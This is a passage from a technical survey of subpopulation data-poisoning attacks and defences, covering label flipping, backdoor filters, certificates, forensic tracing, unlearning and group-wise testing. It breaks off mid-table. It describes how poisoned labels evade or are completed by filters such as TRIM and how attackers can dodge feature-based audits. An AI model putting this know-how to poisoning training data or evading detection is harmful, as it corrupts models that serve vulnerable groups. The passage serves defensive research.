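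Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise privacy methods for discarding rare but valid examples along with errors, and call for training methods that separate the two (*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*). They describe several signals that could help, such as how much independently trained models disagree about an example. These signals may work on scattered mistakes. Flipped labels in a subpopulation attack are harder to separate from valid rare examples, because they are attached to real members of the group and are consistent with one another, as the labels of a valid rare group would be.

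### How local are neural networks?

Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may not decide group by group. As evidence, they point out that no group fell to 0% accuracy at α = 2, whereas a uniformly labelled group would have done so under a majority vote.

That observation has two opposite explanations. True labels outside the group may be limiting the attack, which would make the model less local than the theorem assumes. The model could also be more local than the theorem assumes. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example. If the poison points are spread through the group in the same way as the genuine ones, the nearest example is a poison point with probability α/(1 + α), which is 33% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 67% at α = 2. Accuracy on the group never falls to zero, even though labels outside the group do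 nothing to protect it.

Damage of 60 points at α = 2 therefore doesn't show that a network is using labels from elsewhere. Near-zero damage at that rate, as on the smallest groups of online comments, is better evidence of non-local behaviour, because a majority vote or a nearest-neighbour rule would have lost far more. Even then, the model may only have memorized the false labels as separate exceptions.

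Relying on labels from outside the group has its own drawback. Suppose a drug is safe for most patients but dangerous for people with a rare condition. A model in which the many safe outcomes outweigh the few dangerous ones would resist an attacker who had invented the dangerous ones, but it would also miss the danger if they were real.

### Trusted labels

Both worlds remain possible only if the developer has no other information about the group. Jagielski and colleagues limit their negative result to purely algorithmic defences for this reason, and suggest checking the model against a carefully annotated validation set.

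In the two-worlds example, a few reliable labels are enough to tell the worlds apart. If 90% of the group's members truly have one label, the majority of five randomly chosen, correctly labelled members identifies it 99% of the time. For a group split 60 to 40, five labels identify the majority only 68% of the time, and reaching about 98% takes roughly 100. Groups with mixed labels therefore need the most labels to check, and they are also the groups an attacker can corrupt with the fewest poisoned examples. The labels must also come from a source that the attacker can't influence, and the developer has to know which groups to check.

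### Refusing to answer

A learner can also avoid being wrong in either world by abstaining. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) studied learners that return a label and a number β for each input. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker corrupted at most a fraction β of the training set and the true rule belongs to a class of classifiers fixed in advance. If the learner can't give any guarantee, it abstains.

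This is stronger than a stability certificate, which guarantees only that an attacker could not have changed the prediction. For example, a learner that labels every input negative is perfectly stable but often wrong.

To find the guarantee for an input, the learner considers every classifier in the class that makes errors on at most a fraction β of the training set. If the attacker stayed within that limit, the true rule is among them, so any label they all give the input is correct. Balcan and colleagues prove by another two-worlds argument that no learner can give reliable answers on a larger set of inputs. If two rules differ on at most a fraction 2β of the clean training examples, an attacker can relabel half of the examples where they differ, which leaves the training set equally far from what either rule would have produced.

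In the model with *k* groups, suppose all members of each group share one label, the training set has 10,000 examples, and the attacker can corrupt 100 of them. The learner can always guarantee its predictions for groups with more than 200 members. An attacker can force it to abstain on any smaller group, and for groups of 100 or fewer it can't give the guarantee even without an attack.

Some of those refused answers would have been right, because being certain of an answer requires roughly twice the margin needed for it to be correct. If a group has 150 members and the attacker relabels 60, the true labels still outnumber the false ones 90 to 60. But a developer who allows for 100 corrupted labels cannot rule out that the 90 are the false ones.

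Abstention thus gives small groups no answers instead of wrong ones. That is better where a person can take over the refused cases, as in medical diagnosis, but the attacker can still deny a group service. If there are many groups, the total affected can be large. With 100 groups and 0.1% corruption, every group that makes up 0.2% of inputs or less is exposed, and together these groups could make up almost 20% of all inputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke et al., 2022) found a similar dependence. For linear classifiers, among others, a learner can keep its error proportional to the corrupted share, but the constant of proportionality depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is.

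Balcan and colleagues also worked out a case with continuous inputs. For linear classifiers through the centre of a *d*-dimensional ball with evenly spread data, the learner may have to abstain on a fraction of inputs up to

$$\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\beta + \epsilon)$$

where ϵ allows for sampling error. With 1% corruption, ϵ = 0.1% and nine dimensions, the learner gives guaranteed answers on over 80% of inputs. In 100 dimensions, the same formula promises answers on only about a third.

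The learner must abstain on a new input if two classifiers in the class fit the training data perfectly but disagree about that input. Neural networks that can fit any set of labels always include such a pair, so the learner abstains on every new input and the guarantee never applies. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) addresses this by ranking classifiers by complexity. Its learner guarantees a label if the attacker added at most *b* points and the true rule is simpler than a stated level.

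One of their measures treats a rule as simple near an input if its decision boundary is far from that input. For example, an input might have positive examples at distances 1, 2 and 3 and negative ones at distances 4, 5 and 6. With no poison, labelling the input negative would put the boundary within a distance of 1, so "positive" is guaranteed to be correct if the true boundary is further away than that. If one example may be poisoned, the closest positive one can't be relied on, and the guarantee requires the boundary to be more than 2 away. With two possible poison points, the boundary must be more than 3 away. Allowing for more poison therefore requires the true rule to be simpler near the input.

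That assumption fails for a small group that really is an exception. Three genuine positive examples surrounded by negative ones could receive a guaranteed negative label if the user allows for three poison points and assumes that the boundary is far away. The guarantee would be formally valid, because it covers only rules that are smooth enough, but the group would still be misclassified.

Blum and Saless also observe that an attacker who wants to shrink the set of guaranteed answers does best by adding nothing. The learner must already allow for every classifier with at most *b* errors, and extra points can only rule some of them out. Allowing for an attack therefore reduces the number of guaranteed answers even when nobody attacks. Computation is another obstacle, because the general method of Balcan and colleagues effectively retrains the model for each new input. Blum and Saless found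 faster algorithms for several measures of complexity, but proved that for one of them the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. The conjecture is that if the most data-efficient learner needs *s* clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than *n*/*s* poisoned examples in a training set of *n*, up to a constant factor. The reasoning is that when *n*/*s* examples are poisoned, a random sample of *s* contains one of them on average. They verified the conjecture in several cases but did not prove it in general.

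For a locally dependent learner, the conjecture agrees with the impossibility theorem. Such a learner needs about 1/γ examples before it can expect to see one member of a group with share γ. Setting *s* = 1/γ gives a tolerable dose of about γ*n*, the number of group members in the training set. Under the conjecture, a less local learner could tolerate more poison if what it learns from other cars helps it recognise green ones, because it would then need fewer examples.

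This suggests that making learners more data-efficient is a practical defence. Wang and colleagues tested it with deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi that splits the training set into many parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Since each poison point enters only one part, it can change at most one vote. By using different data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), Wang and colleagues doubled the amount of poison that the method provably withstands on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, without losing accuracy.

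Small groups benefit least from this method. If a developer spreads a group of 50 over 100 parts at random, about 60 of the parts receive no member. The models trained on those parts can classify the group correctly only by generalizing from other data, and they would outvote the rest if the group is an exception to the pattern in that data.

Training on a small random sample has the same drawback. An algorithm in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) first draws a subsample of about √(*v*/β) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where β is the poisoned share and *v* measures the flexibility of the class. For a learner that chooses one label for each of 100 groups, *v* is 100. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, the subsample has about 1,000 examples and contains 0.1 poison points on average. A group that makes up 1% of the data has about ten members in the subsample, but a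 group that makes up 0.05% is missing about 60% of the time.

The conjecture concerns attacks on a single known input, and Suya and colleagues warn against extending it to attacks on many inputs. Adding up the harm to separate inputs assumes that the attacker can poison each one independently, but the poison for one may not be compatible with the poison for another. This problem doesn't arise within a group if the learner is strictly local, because the same poison points change the label for every member. If a network divides the group into smaller regions, changing the predictions for the whole group could take considerably more poison than changing the prediction for one member.

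## Filtering poisoned points out of the training data

A filter deletes suspicious examples from the training set, and the developer trains on the rest. The impossibility theorem rules out a reliable filter for a strictly local learner that has no trusted labels. Most real models also use labels from outside the group, so filtering could still work for them. Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks against several existing filters, none of which was designed to account for groups.

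### What each filter assumes

TRIM assumes that poison points have a high loss. It trains a model on all the data, ranks the points by loss, drops a set number with the highest losses and retrains on the rest. It then ranks the whole dataset again, so a dropped point can return, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. Another filter, ILTM, is the same procedure when applied to general models. TRIM might catch a group attack because a horse labelled "truck" should have a high loss as long as thousands of other horses have the right label.

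SEVER assumes that poison points pull the parameters in an unusual direction. It computes the gradient *g*ᵢ of the loss on each point, subtracts the average gradient *ḡ*, and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each point's score is

$$\tau_i = \bigl((g_i - \bar g)^{\top} v\bigr)^2$$

SEVER removes the points with the highest outlier scores and retrains the model. In a group attack, the poisoned points have similar inputs and the same wrong label, so their gradients should point in a similar direction and stand out as a group.

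Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to detect backdoors. Both examine the poisoned model's internal representations of the training inputs, one class at a time. Activation clustering splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the class's representations vary most and removes the points that lie furthest along it. If an attacker has labelled a cluster of horses as trucks, the "truck" class contains a group of similar images that don't belong there, and either method could find them.

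There was also reason to doubt from the start that TRIM and SEVER would stop a subpopulation attack, because they are meant to protect overall accuracy, which such an attack barely lowers.

### How TRIM can complete the attack

Jagielski and colleagues show the danger with logistic regression on artificial data. The data contain three groups of 20 points, and the attacker adds 30 mislabeled points to the second group. The model fits the poisoned points, so that group's genuine points have high loss and TRIM deletes them.

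A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the model fits the second group on its own and gives the false label a probability of 30/50, or 0.6. The loss is then 0.51 on each poison point and 0.92 on each clean one. TRIM has to remove 30 points, so it removes all 20 clean points first, then ten poison points, which have the next highest losses if the model fits the other two groups well. The 20 points left in the group all carry the false label, and the retrained model gives that label a probability of almost 1. This raises the losses on the clean points even further, so TRIM never puts them back.

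With 15 poison points, the outcome reverses. The true label has a probability of 20/35, the loss is 0.56 on clean points and 0.85 on poison points, and TRIM removes exactly the 15 false labels. For a learner that treats each group in isolation, TRIM therefore keeps whichever label is in the majority, which repairs the damage when α is below 1 and makes it worse when α is above 1.

SEVER has the same weakness. In logistic regression, a point's gradient grows with the gap between its label and the predicted probability. Here that gap is 0.4 for each of the 30 poison points and 0.6 for each of the 20 clean ones. The two groups' gradients cancel, since 30 × 0.4 equals 20 × 0.6, but each clean point stands out more than each poison point. Jagielski and colleagues report similar results for SEVER on the artificial data.

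### The tests on faces and film reviews

Jagielski and colleagues told TRIM and SEVER exactly how many poison points to remove, which a real developer would have to guess, so the results show these filters at their best. The table gives the target damage, in percentage points, for four heavily damaged clusters at each poisoning rate on UTKFace. Only the model's last layer was trained. Each cell shows the damage without a filter, with TRIM and with SEVER.

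| α | First cluster | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 | 13 / 2 / 5 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 | 19 / 14 / 9 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 | 33 / 12 / 18 |

At α = 2, TRIM removed all the damage to one cluster but increased the damage to another from 24 points to 26. SEVER left 17 or 18 points of damage in every cluster. Jagielski and colleagues stress this unevenness, and a developer who needs to protect a particular group can't rely on either filter. On average, though, both filters reduced the damage at every poisoning rate.

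TRIM's success fits the majority argument at α = 0.5 but not at α = 2, where false labels outnumbered true ones two to one. A plausible explanation is that a model with only its last layer trained can't easily isolate a cluster, so true labels on similar faces outside the cluster kept the loss on many poison points high.

Part of the improvement may also be chance, because clusters picked for having high damage when no filter was used would tend to show less damage after any retraining. A cluster with 60 training images has only about 50 test images, so the rise from 24 to 26 points could come from a changed prediction on a single face.

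TRIM did worse on film reviews. At α = 2, it did not reduce the damage when only the last part of BERT was trained, and it reduced the damage by about 8% when every layer was trained.

The two backdoor filters were tested on the worst-hit cluster of each dataset, at α = 1 for UTKFace and α = 2 for IMDB.

| Data and filter | Share of poison found | Share of training set removed | Target damage before and after | Collateral damage |
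|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2%, 18.8% | 3.8% |
| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2%, 29.0% | 1.5% |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6%, 47.7% | 1.3% |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6%, 51.7% | 0.6% |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance on the film reviews, since a filter that deleted 15% of the data at random would find about 15% of the poison. Activation clustering found every poison point on UTKFace, but these were only about 40 of the roughly 1,800 images it deleted. Since no false labels from the attack remained, the remaining 18.8% damage must come from the loss of clean images or from noise in a small test group.

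### Features that never learned the labels

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for false labels inside a model that has already learned to fit them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters using FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the images unchanged. FLIP plants a backdoor rather than targeting a natural group, but it resembles the relabelling version of a subpopulation attack.

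One test scores each image by how many of its nearest neighbours carry a different label. For an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, this score had an AUC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's own features, barely better than guessing. On features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, the AUC was 0.967. Features from the same architecture as the poisoned model, trained on clean labels, gave 0.995, so the poor result came from fitting the poison rather than from the architecture.

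Dey and Islam's best audit compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class and deletes images that fit another class much better than their own. The next table shows how many clean images each method deleted to catch 90% of the false labels. SPECTRE is a more robust variant of spectral signatures.

| Method | Attack on trucks | Attack on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |
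| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Class averages on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |

Dey and Islam also retrained the victim model after filtering, because a good detection score did not reliably predict how the final model would behave. Deleting images at the audit's threshold cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% in the attack on trucks and from 94.7% to 24.3% in the one on dogs. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the audit on dogs (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the backdoor's success rate was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit.

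An attacker who knows about the audit can evade it. When the attacker chose flips that would score low, the audit found only 1.4% of them in the attack on dogs. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well. A classifier using only its features labels 96.3% of the images correctly, and Dey and Islam did not test images unlike DINOv2's training images, such as medical scans.

Better features alone would not solve the problem of a poisoned majority. If an image's nearest neighbours all come from its own group, then at α = 2 two thirds of them carry the false label, and a rule that deletes images whose labels differ from most of their neighbours' would delete the correctly labelled ones. Comparing images with class averages should work better, because a class is much larger than a group. A horse labelled "truck" still resembles the average horse, even if most horses in its cluster are also labelled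 "truck". This advantage disappears when the group is atypical of its class, or when the features are only weakly related to the label, as with income.

### What filters do to honest minorities

These filters delete points that don't fit the rest of the data, and clean examples from rare groups often don't fit either. Feldman's argument about long-tailed data implies that a model needs many of these examples. It has few others like them to learn from, so its loss on these examples stays high until it memorizes them.

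Suppose an unpoisoned training set of 10,000 examples includes 50 people whose correct labels differ from those of similar people. As a precaution, a developer filters out the 100 points with the highest loss. If all 50 people are among them, the retrained model will probably get the whole group wrong, which is the result a subpopulation attacker would want, yet overall accuracy will fall by only half a percentage point. Accuracy might even rise if the other 50 points were real mistakes. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that tuning a method for average prediction can conceal errors in a small group.

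The risk grows with the number of points a filter removes, and developers who don't know how many points are poisoned have reason to set that number high. SPECTRE had to delete 20% of every class to stop the attack on trucks. Jagielski and colleagues report deletions only as a share of the whole training set, so their results don't show which groups lost the most clean points.

Counting the deleted points by group before retraining would be an easy precaution. If a filter removes 1% of the data but 60% of one group, it has removed either poisoned points or legitimate data from a minority group. Someone who knows the correct labels has to determine which, because the filter's scores don't distinguish the two cases.

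### Training against false labels

A developer can also keep all the data and make the model less sensitive to individual labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, which does this with a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker ranks the training points by how strongly they determine a support vector machine's boundary and flips the labels of a few points picked at random from the top of the list. The model then takes a training step on the altered labels.

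FLORAL stayed more accurate than the comparison methods as the number of false labels grew, including on film reviews. But both the simulated attacker and the published attacks in the tests aimed to raise overall error, not error on a natural group. Training against a few scattered flips may not prepare a model for a hundred points in one small region that all carry the same false label.

### Certificates against changed labels

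A certificate proves that changing up to a certain number of training labels cannot alter the model's prediction for a given input. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificate of this kind for neural networks. An extremely wide network trained with a suitable loss behaves like a support vector machine, which makes it possible to search for the worst possible relabelling. The search is feasible only with a few hundred labelled points.

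Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. With two classes and strong enough regularization, the wide network's prediction reduces to a weighted vote:

$$\text{prediction}(t) = \text{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i y_i\, Q(t, i)\Bigr)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of training point *i* (+1 or −1), and *Q*(*t*, *i*) measures how similar that point is to the input *t*, according to the network. The attacker does best by flipping the labels that most strongly support the prediction.

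For example, suppose an input has a similarity of 1 to each of the 50 members of its group, all labeled +1, and a similarity of 0.1 to each of 700 points outside the group, 300 labeled +1 and 400 labeled −1. The sum is 50 + 30 − 40 = 40. Each flip inside the group lowers the sum by 2, so the prediction stays +1 through 20 flips and changes at the 21st. If 400 of the outside points were labeled +1 and 300 were labeled −1, the prediction would stay +1 through 30 flips. The certificate thus counts the support that a group gets from the rest of the data, which the impossibility theorem assumes is absent.

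On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used deep partition aggregation with ten voting models, and half of the correctly classified test images were certified against at least 219 flips. With a single model trained on all the data, some images were still certified against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set.

The median certificate of 219 label changes is hard to apply to a group attack. A group with a 1% share of CIFAR-10 has 500 training images, and an attacker who relabels a majority of them changes at least 251 labels, slightly more than the median certificate allows. The members of a vulnerable group could also all have certificates below the median. Each certificate applies to one input, so a developer could list them by group, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report them for whole test sets. The certificates cover only changed labels, so they give no guarantee against the original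 attack, which adds points. They are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

A certificate for one input allows the attacker to choose the best flips for that input alone. In a group attack, the same flips have to work on many inputs, so separate certificates overestimate the danger. Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived a collective certificate, which finds the worst single set of flips for an entire test set. Applied only to a group's test points, the same method would directly bound target damage under relabelling. They used it on whole test sets, mainly for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

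### Tracing a failure back to the poison

Other methods start after deployment, when somebody reports a wrong prediction. Poison Forensics clusters the training points by their gradients and approximately removes the influence of one cluster at a time from the model. If the wrong prediction doesn't change, it rules those points out. GAS compares gradients directly and flags the training points whose gradients are most closely aligned with the gradient on the failed input. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that both work less well when the training data are unbalanced, which could be a problem for rare groups.

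*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) was tested on subpopulation attacks, among other attacks. It applies when several organizations train a model together without showing each other their data, so nobody can inspect or filter the examples. When the model fails on an input, UTrace tries to identify the data owner responsible. It scores each owner's training points by how closely their gradients align with the failed input's, then averages that owner's highest scores (using the top 32 worked well for several attacks). An owner with a few dozen poisoned points among thousands of clean ones can therefore still get a high score.

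Rose, Lycklama and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten owners and spread the poison over the data of one to four of them. They set a strict threshold for flagging an owner, meant to keep false positives at about 0.1%. The table shows how many of the owners with poisoned data each method flagged in the subpopulation attacks.

| Poisoned owners | UTrace | Tracing by unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% |
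| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 3 | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 2% |

Tracing by unlearning removes one owner's influence at a time and checks whether the error goes away. It fails when several owners hold similar poison, because the others' poison still causes the error. UTrace misses most of the four owners at this threshold, but its ranking is much better than you would expect from the 24%. Its average precision, which is 1 when every poisoned owner ranks above every honest one, stayed above 0.98, so an investigator who checked the top-ranked owners would usually find the poisoned ones.

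Someone first has to suspect an attack. This is hard when the input the model got wrong has no trigger, because clean models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### Removing the damage afterwards

Once a developer knows which points are poisoned, the surest repair is to retrain the model without them. If the poisoned points entered partway through training, the developer can shorten the retraining by starting from a saved copy of the model. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to return to the last copy saved before the attack and repeat the later training on clean data, which produces a model equivalent to one never trained on the poisoned points. If the poisoned data was used from the first step, there is no such copy to return to.

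Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to avoid retraining it from scratch. A common method is gradient ascent, which takes small steps that raise the loss on the poison points. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to models that summarize text. With about 1,000 detected poison points, it took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. The method relies on the poison points being distinct enough for the steps to leave clean behaviour alone. That assumption is doubtful in a subpopulation attack, where the poison points are copies of real group members. If the detector has also flagged honest members, gradient ascent trains the model to get them wrong.

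Removing the poison's influence can fail even when detection is perfect. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the points to be forgotten were all poison. Existing unlearning methods often left the unwanted behaviour in place across several attacks and architectures. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes the same work and adds that the unlearned models still responded to the poison pattern, while models retrained on clean data did not. *Position* lists the effects as lower accuracy, targeted errors and backdoors, so it is reasonable to expect unlearning to fail on natural groups too, but that has not been measured.

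The right repair also depends on how the attacker made the poison. If the attacker added copies, deleting them restores the original data. If the attacker relabelled 40 of a group's 60 members, deleting those 40 leaves only 20 examples to learn from, so the model may stay weak on the group. Correcting the 40 labels restores all 60 examples, but requires someone who knows the correct labels.

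## Testing a model group by group

A developer who can't find the poison in the training data can still test the finished model for damage. Overall accuracy gives little warning. If the target group has share γ, the overall error rate rises by

$$\gamma \times \text{Target} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{Collat}$$

When Jagielski and colleagues attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, target damage averaged 61.6 points and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. With 100 clusters, the average cluster holds 1% of the data (γ = 0.01), so the overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 61.6 + 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.9 points. The target group accounts for only 0.6 of those points, so most of the additional errors fall outside it, as they did with the smaller network.

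A developer would need a clean model for comparison to notice the drop. The clean model's accuracy was 86.3%, so the poisoned model would score about 84.4%. A test set of 10,000 images measures that score to within about 0.7 points, but a developer who sees only the poisoned model's score has no reason to expect 86.3%. The score would even look respectable, since a smaller network trained on the same clean images reached only 80.3%.

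A developer can use an earlier version of the model in place of the clean one if it was trained before the data was poisoned. Comparing it with the current version group by group would expose a sudden 60-point loss. *CASPER* (2026) describes a way to choose which groups to retest first when a system built on a language model changes.

### Trucks mistaken for cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* gives an extreme example of damage that overall accuracy doesn't show. The task is to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at intersections in Melbourne. Of the six classes, cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. The attack relabelled 48 of about 182 training trucks as cars. Over three training runs, the poisoned models classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at the clean model's 87.6%.

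About 134 trucks kept their true label, so α was about 0.36, and a majority vote among the trucks would still have given the right answer. The reported attack is therefore far more effective than most label flipping at such a low rate. One reason may be that the model had learned little about trucks to begin with. Answering "car" every time would give an accuracy of 84.4%, 3.2 points below the trained model. If that model classified every car correctly, it got only about a fifth of the other vehicles right.

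The figures don't show how much damage the attack did, because they don't include the clean model's accuracy on trucks. The paper reports that the clean model mistook about 0% of trucks for cars. If the clean model classified nearly all trucks correctly, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but overall accuracy didn't change. Either the poisoned models improved on other vehicles by enough to offset the loss, or the clean model already mistook most trucks for something other than cars. In the second case, the attack mainly replaced one wrong answer with another, and the target damage was small.

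Another reason for caution is that the paper lists 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning level, more than the training set contained. The results also probably rest on only about 39 test trucks. In a further test, the attack also stamped a small patch on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks to act as a trigger. The model mistook 94.87% of test trucks for cars whether or not they carried the patch, and that percentage equals 37 out of 39.

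The paper also argues that an attack on one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, whatever the model or method. This follows from the formula above if collateral damage is zero, since the drop is then γ × Target, which is at most γ. The limit doesn't hold when there is collateral damage. The CIFAR-10 attack lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points for a group with a 1% share, nearly twice the limit. The limit also assumes that the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set. Even so, an attacker can destroy a model's performance on a rare group while lowering its overall accuracy only slightly.

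A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gives each answer for each true class, would expose the error on trucks because the target group is a whole class. Given the damage figures above, an attack on a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class would lower that class's accuracy by only about 7 points, and the developer might conclude that the class was harder than the others.

### What a trusted test set can reveal

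Suppose a developer has *m* test points from one group, with labels known to be correct, and expects accuracy *p*. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 100 test examples and an expected accuracy of 86.3%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. Target damage of 61.6 percentage points would reduce accuracy on the group to about 25%, which is about 18 standard errors below the expected value, so anyone who tested that group would notice the drop.

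The trusted labels can't come from the collected data. If the developer sets aside a random part of it for testing, the test set will contain poison too. At α = 2, two thirds of the group's test labels would be false. A poisoned model that always gave the group the false label would then score 67% on it, while a perfect model would score 33%.

Trusted labels cost money. If examples are drawn at random, someone has to label about 10,000 of them to find 100 members of a group that makes up 1% of the data. When a feature that identifies the group, such as age, is already on record, testers can pick out its members before labelling, which is much cheaper. One group then needs only 100 labels, and 10,000 labels cover 100 separate groups.

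The developer also has to know which groups to test, and there can be very many. If a dataset records eight features, there are 92 ways to choose one, two or three of them, and each choice divides people into one group per combination of values. Rose and colleagues obtained 4,338 groups of low-income people from UCI Adult this way.

Testing every group produces false alarms. A developer who flags every group whose score would occur by chance less than 5% of the time will flag about 217 of 4,338 unharmed groups. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the damage must be larger before the test detects it. The table gives the damage, in percentage points, that a test would detect four times out of five if the group's clean accuracy were known to be 86.3%.

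| Trusted test points in the group | Standard error | Damage detected, one group tested | Damage detected, 4,338 groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.9 | 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 10 | 21 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 5 | 10 |

The worst attacks on CIFAR-10 would be obvious even with 25 test examples per group and thousands of tests. The weak attacks on film reviews, which lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the targeted group by about 6 percentage points on average, would usually go undetected unless the developer had 400 examples from that group and already suspected it.

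Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be, particularly when groups overlap. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It ranks the *K* groups by p-value (the probability of a result at least that bad by chance), finds the largest rank *j* for which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{K}\,q$$

and flags the groups up to that rank. With *K* = 4,338 and *q* = 10%, a single damaged group needs a p-value below 0.000023, but if ten groups pass, the tenth needs only 0.00023.

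Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, compared Benjamini–Hochberg with their own method, JANUS, which shuffles the group labels to find how large a gap in error rates can arise by chance. With both methods, each finding then had to pass a second check by reappearing in a separate half of the data. To count false alarms, the researchers shuffled a language model's errors in three test sets so that no real pattern remained. The second check is worth having because it reduced false alarms for both methods. Benjamini–Hochberg, the older method, reported at least one false pattern in 5% to 7% of trials before the check and in about 1.5% after it, while JANUS did so in 10% to 23% before and 3% to 9% after.

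Their simulations also show that small test sets can reliably reveal only large differences. With 115 to 160 examples, a true difference had to be at least 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time, even though the affected group made up half of the examples. A poisoned group that made up 1% of such a test set would have only one or two examples in it.

The other difficulty is that the poisoned group may match none of the groups on the developer's list. A cluster chosen with ClusterMatch can cut across age, race and every other annotation. If a share *s* of the tested group belongs to the poisoned cluster, the measured damage is

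$$s \times \text{Target} + (1-s) \times \text{Collat}$$

With the CIFAR-10 figures, the tested group's accuracy falls by about 13 points when a fifth of the group belongs to the cluster, but by only 2.5 points when a fiftieth does. The developer could test a thousand annotated groups without finding a large drop in any of them.

### Searching for failing groups automatically

Slice discovery methods look for groups that nobody has listed. They take a finished model and a labelled validation set, and search for examples that the model gets wrong and that also resemble one another. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, did this in three steps:

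1. Convert each input into a list of numbers with a network trained on pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP for photographs.
2. Fit a set of overlapping clusters to these lists, the true labels and the model's answers together. Horses that the model calls trucks can then form a separate cluster from horses that it gets right.
3. Find the phrase whose own list of numbers best matches what distinguishes the cluster from the rest of its class.

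"Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings" tested its method in 1,235 settings, each with a model known to fail on a particular group. The method identified that group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, precision fell by nearly 15 points when the method used the failing model's own features instead of features from CLIP, a separately trained network. A developer who suspects poisoning has further reason to use an outside network, because training on false labels can change the poisoned model's features in ways that hide the problem.

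A more recent method scores errors and resemblance directly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each validation example to its ten nearest neighbours. They then choose weights *w* between 0 and 1 that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}$$

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is among the neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small. Ten misclassified images scattered across the data contribute only their losses. If the ten are all neighbours of one another, they also contribute 90λ, one λ for each link, so the method prefers them.

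Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 public settings in which the failing group was rare, had misleading correlations or had noisy labels. The table shows the percentage of each method's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the failing group.

| Method | Rare group | Misleading correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 18.1 | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 28.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
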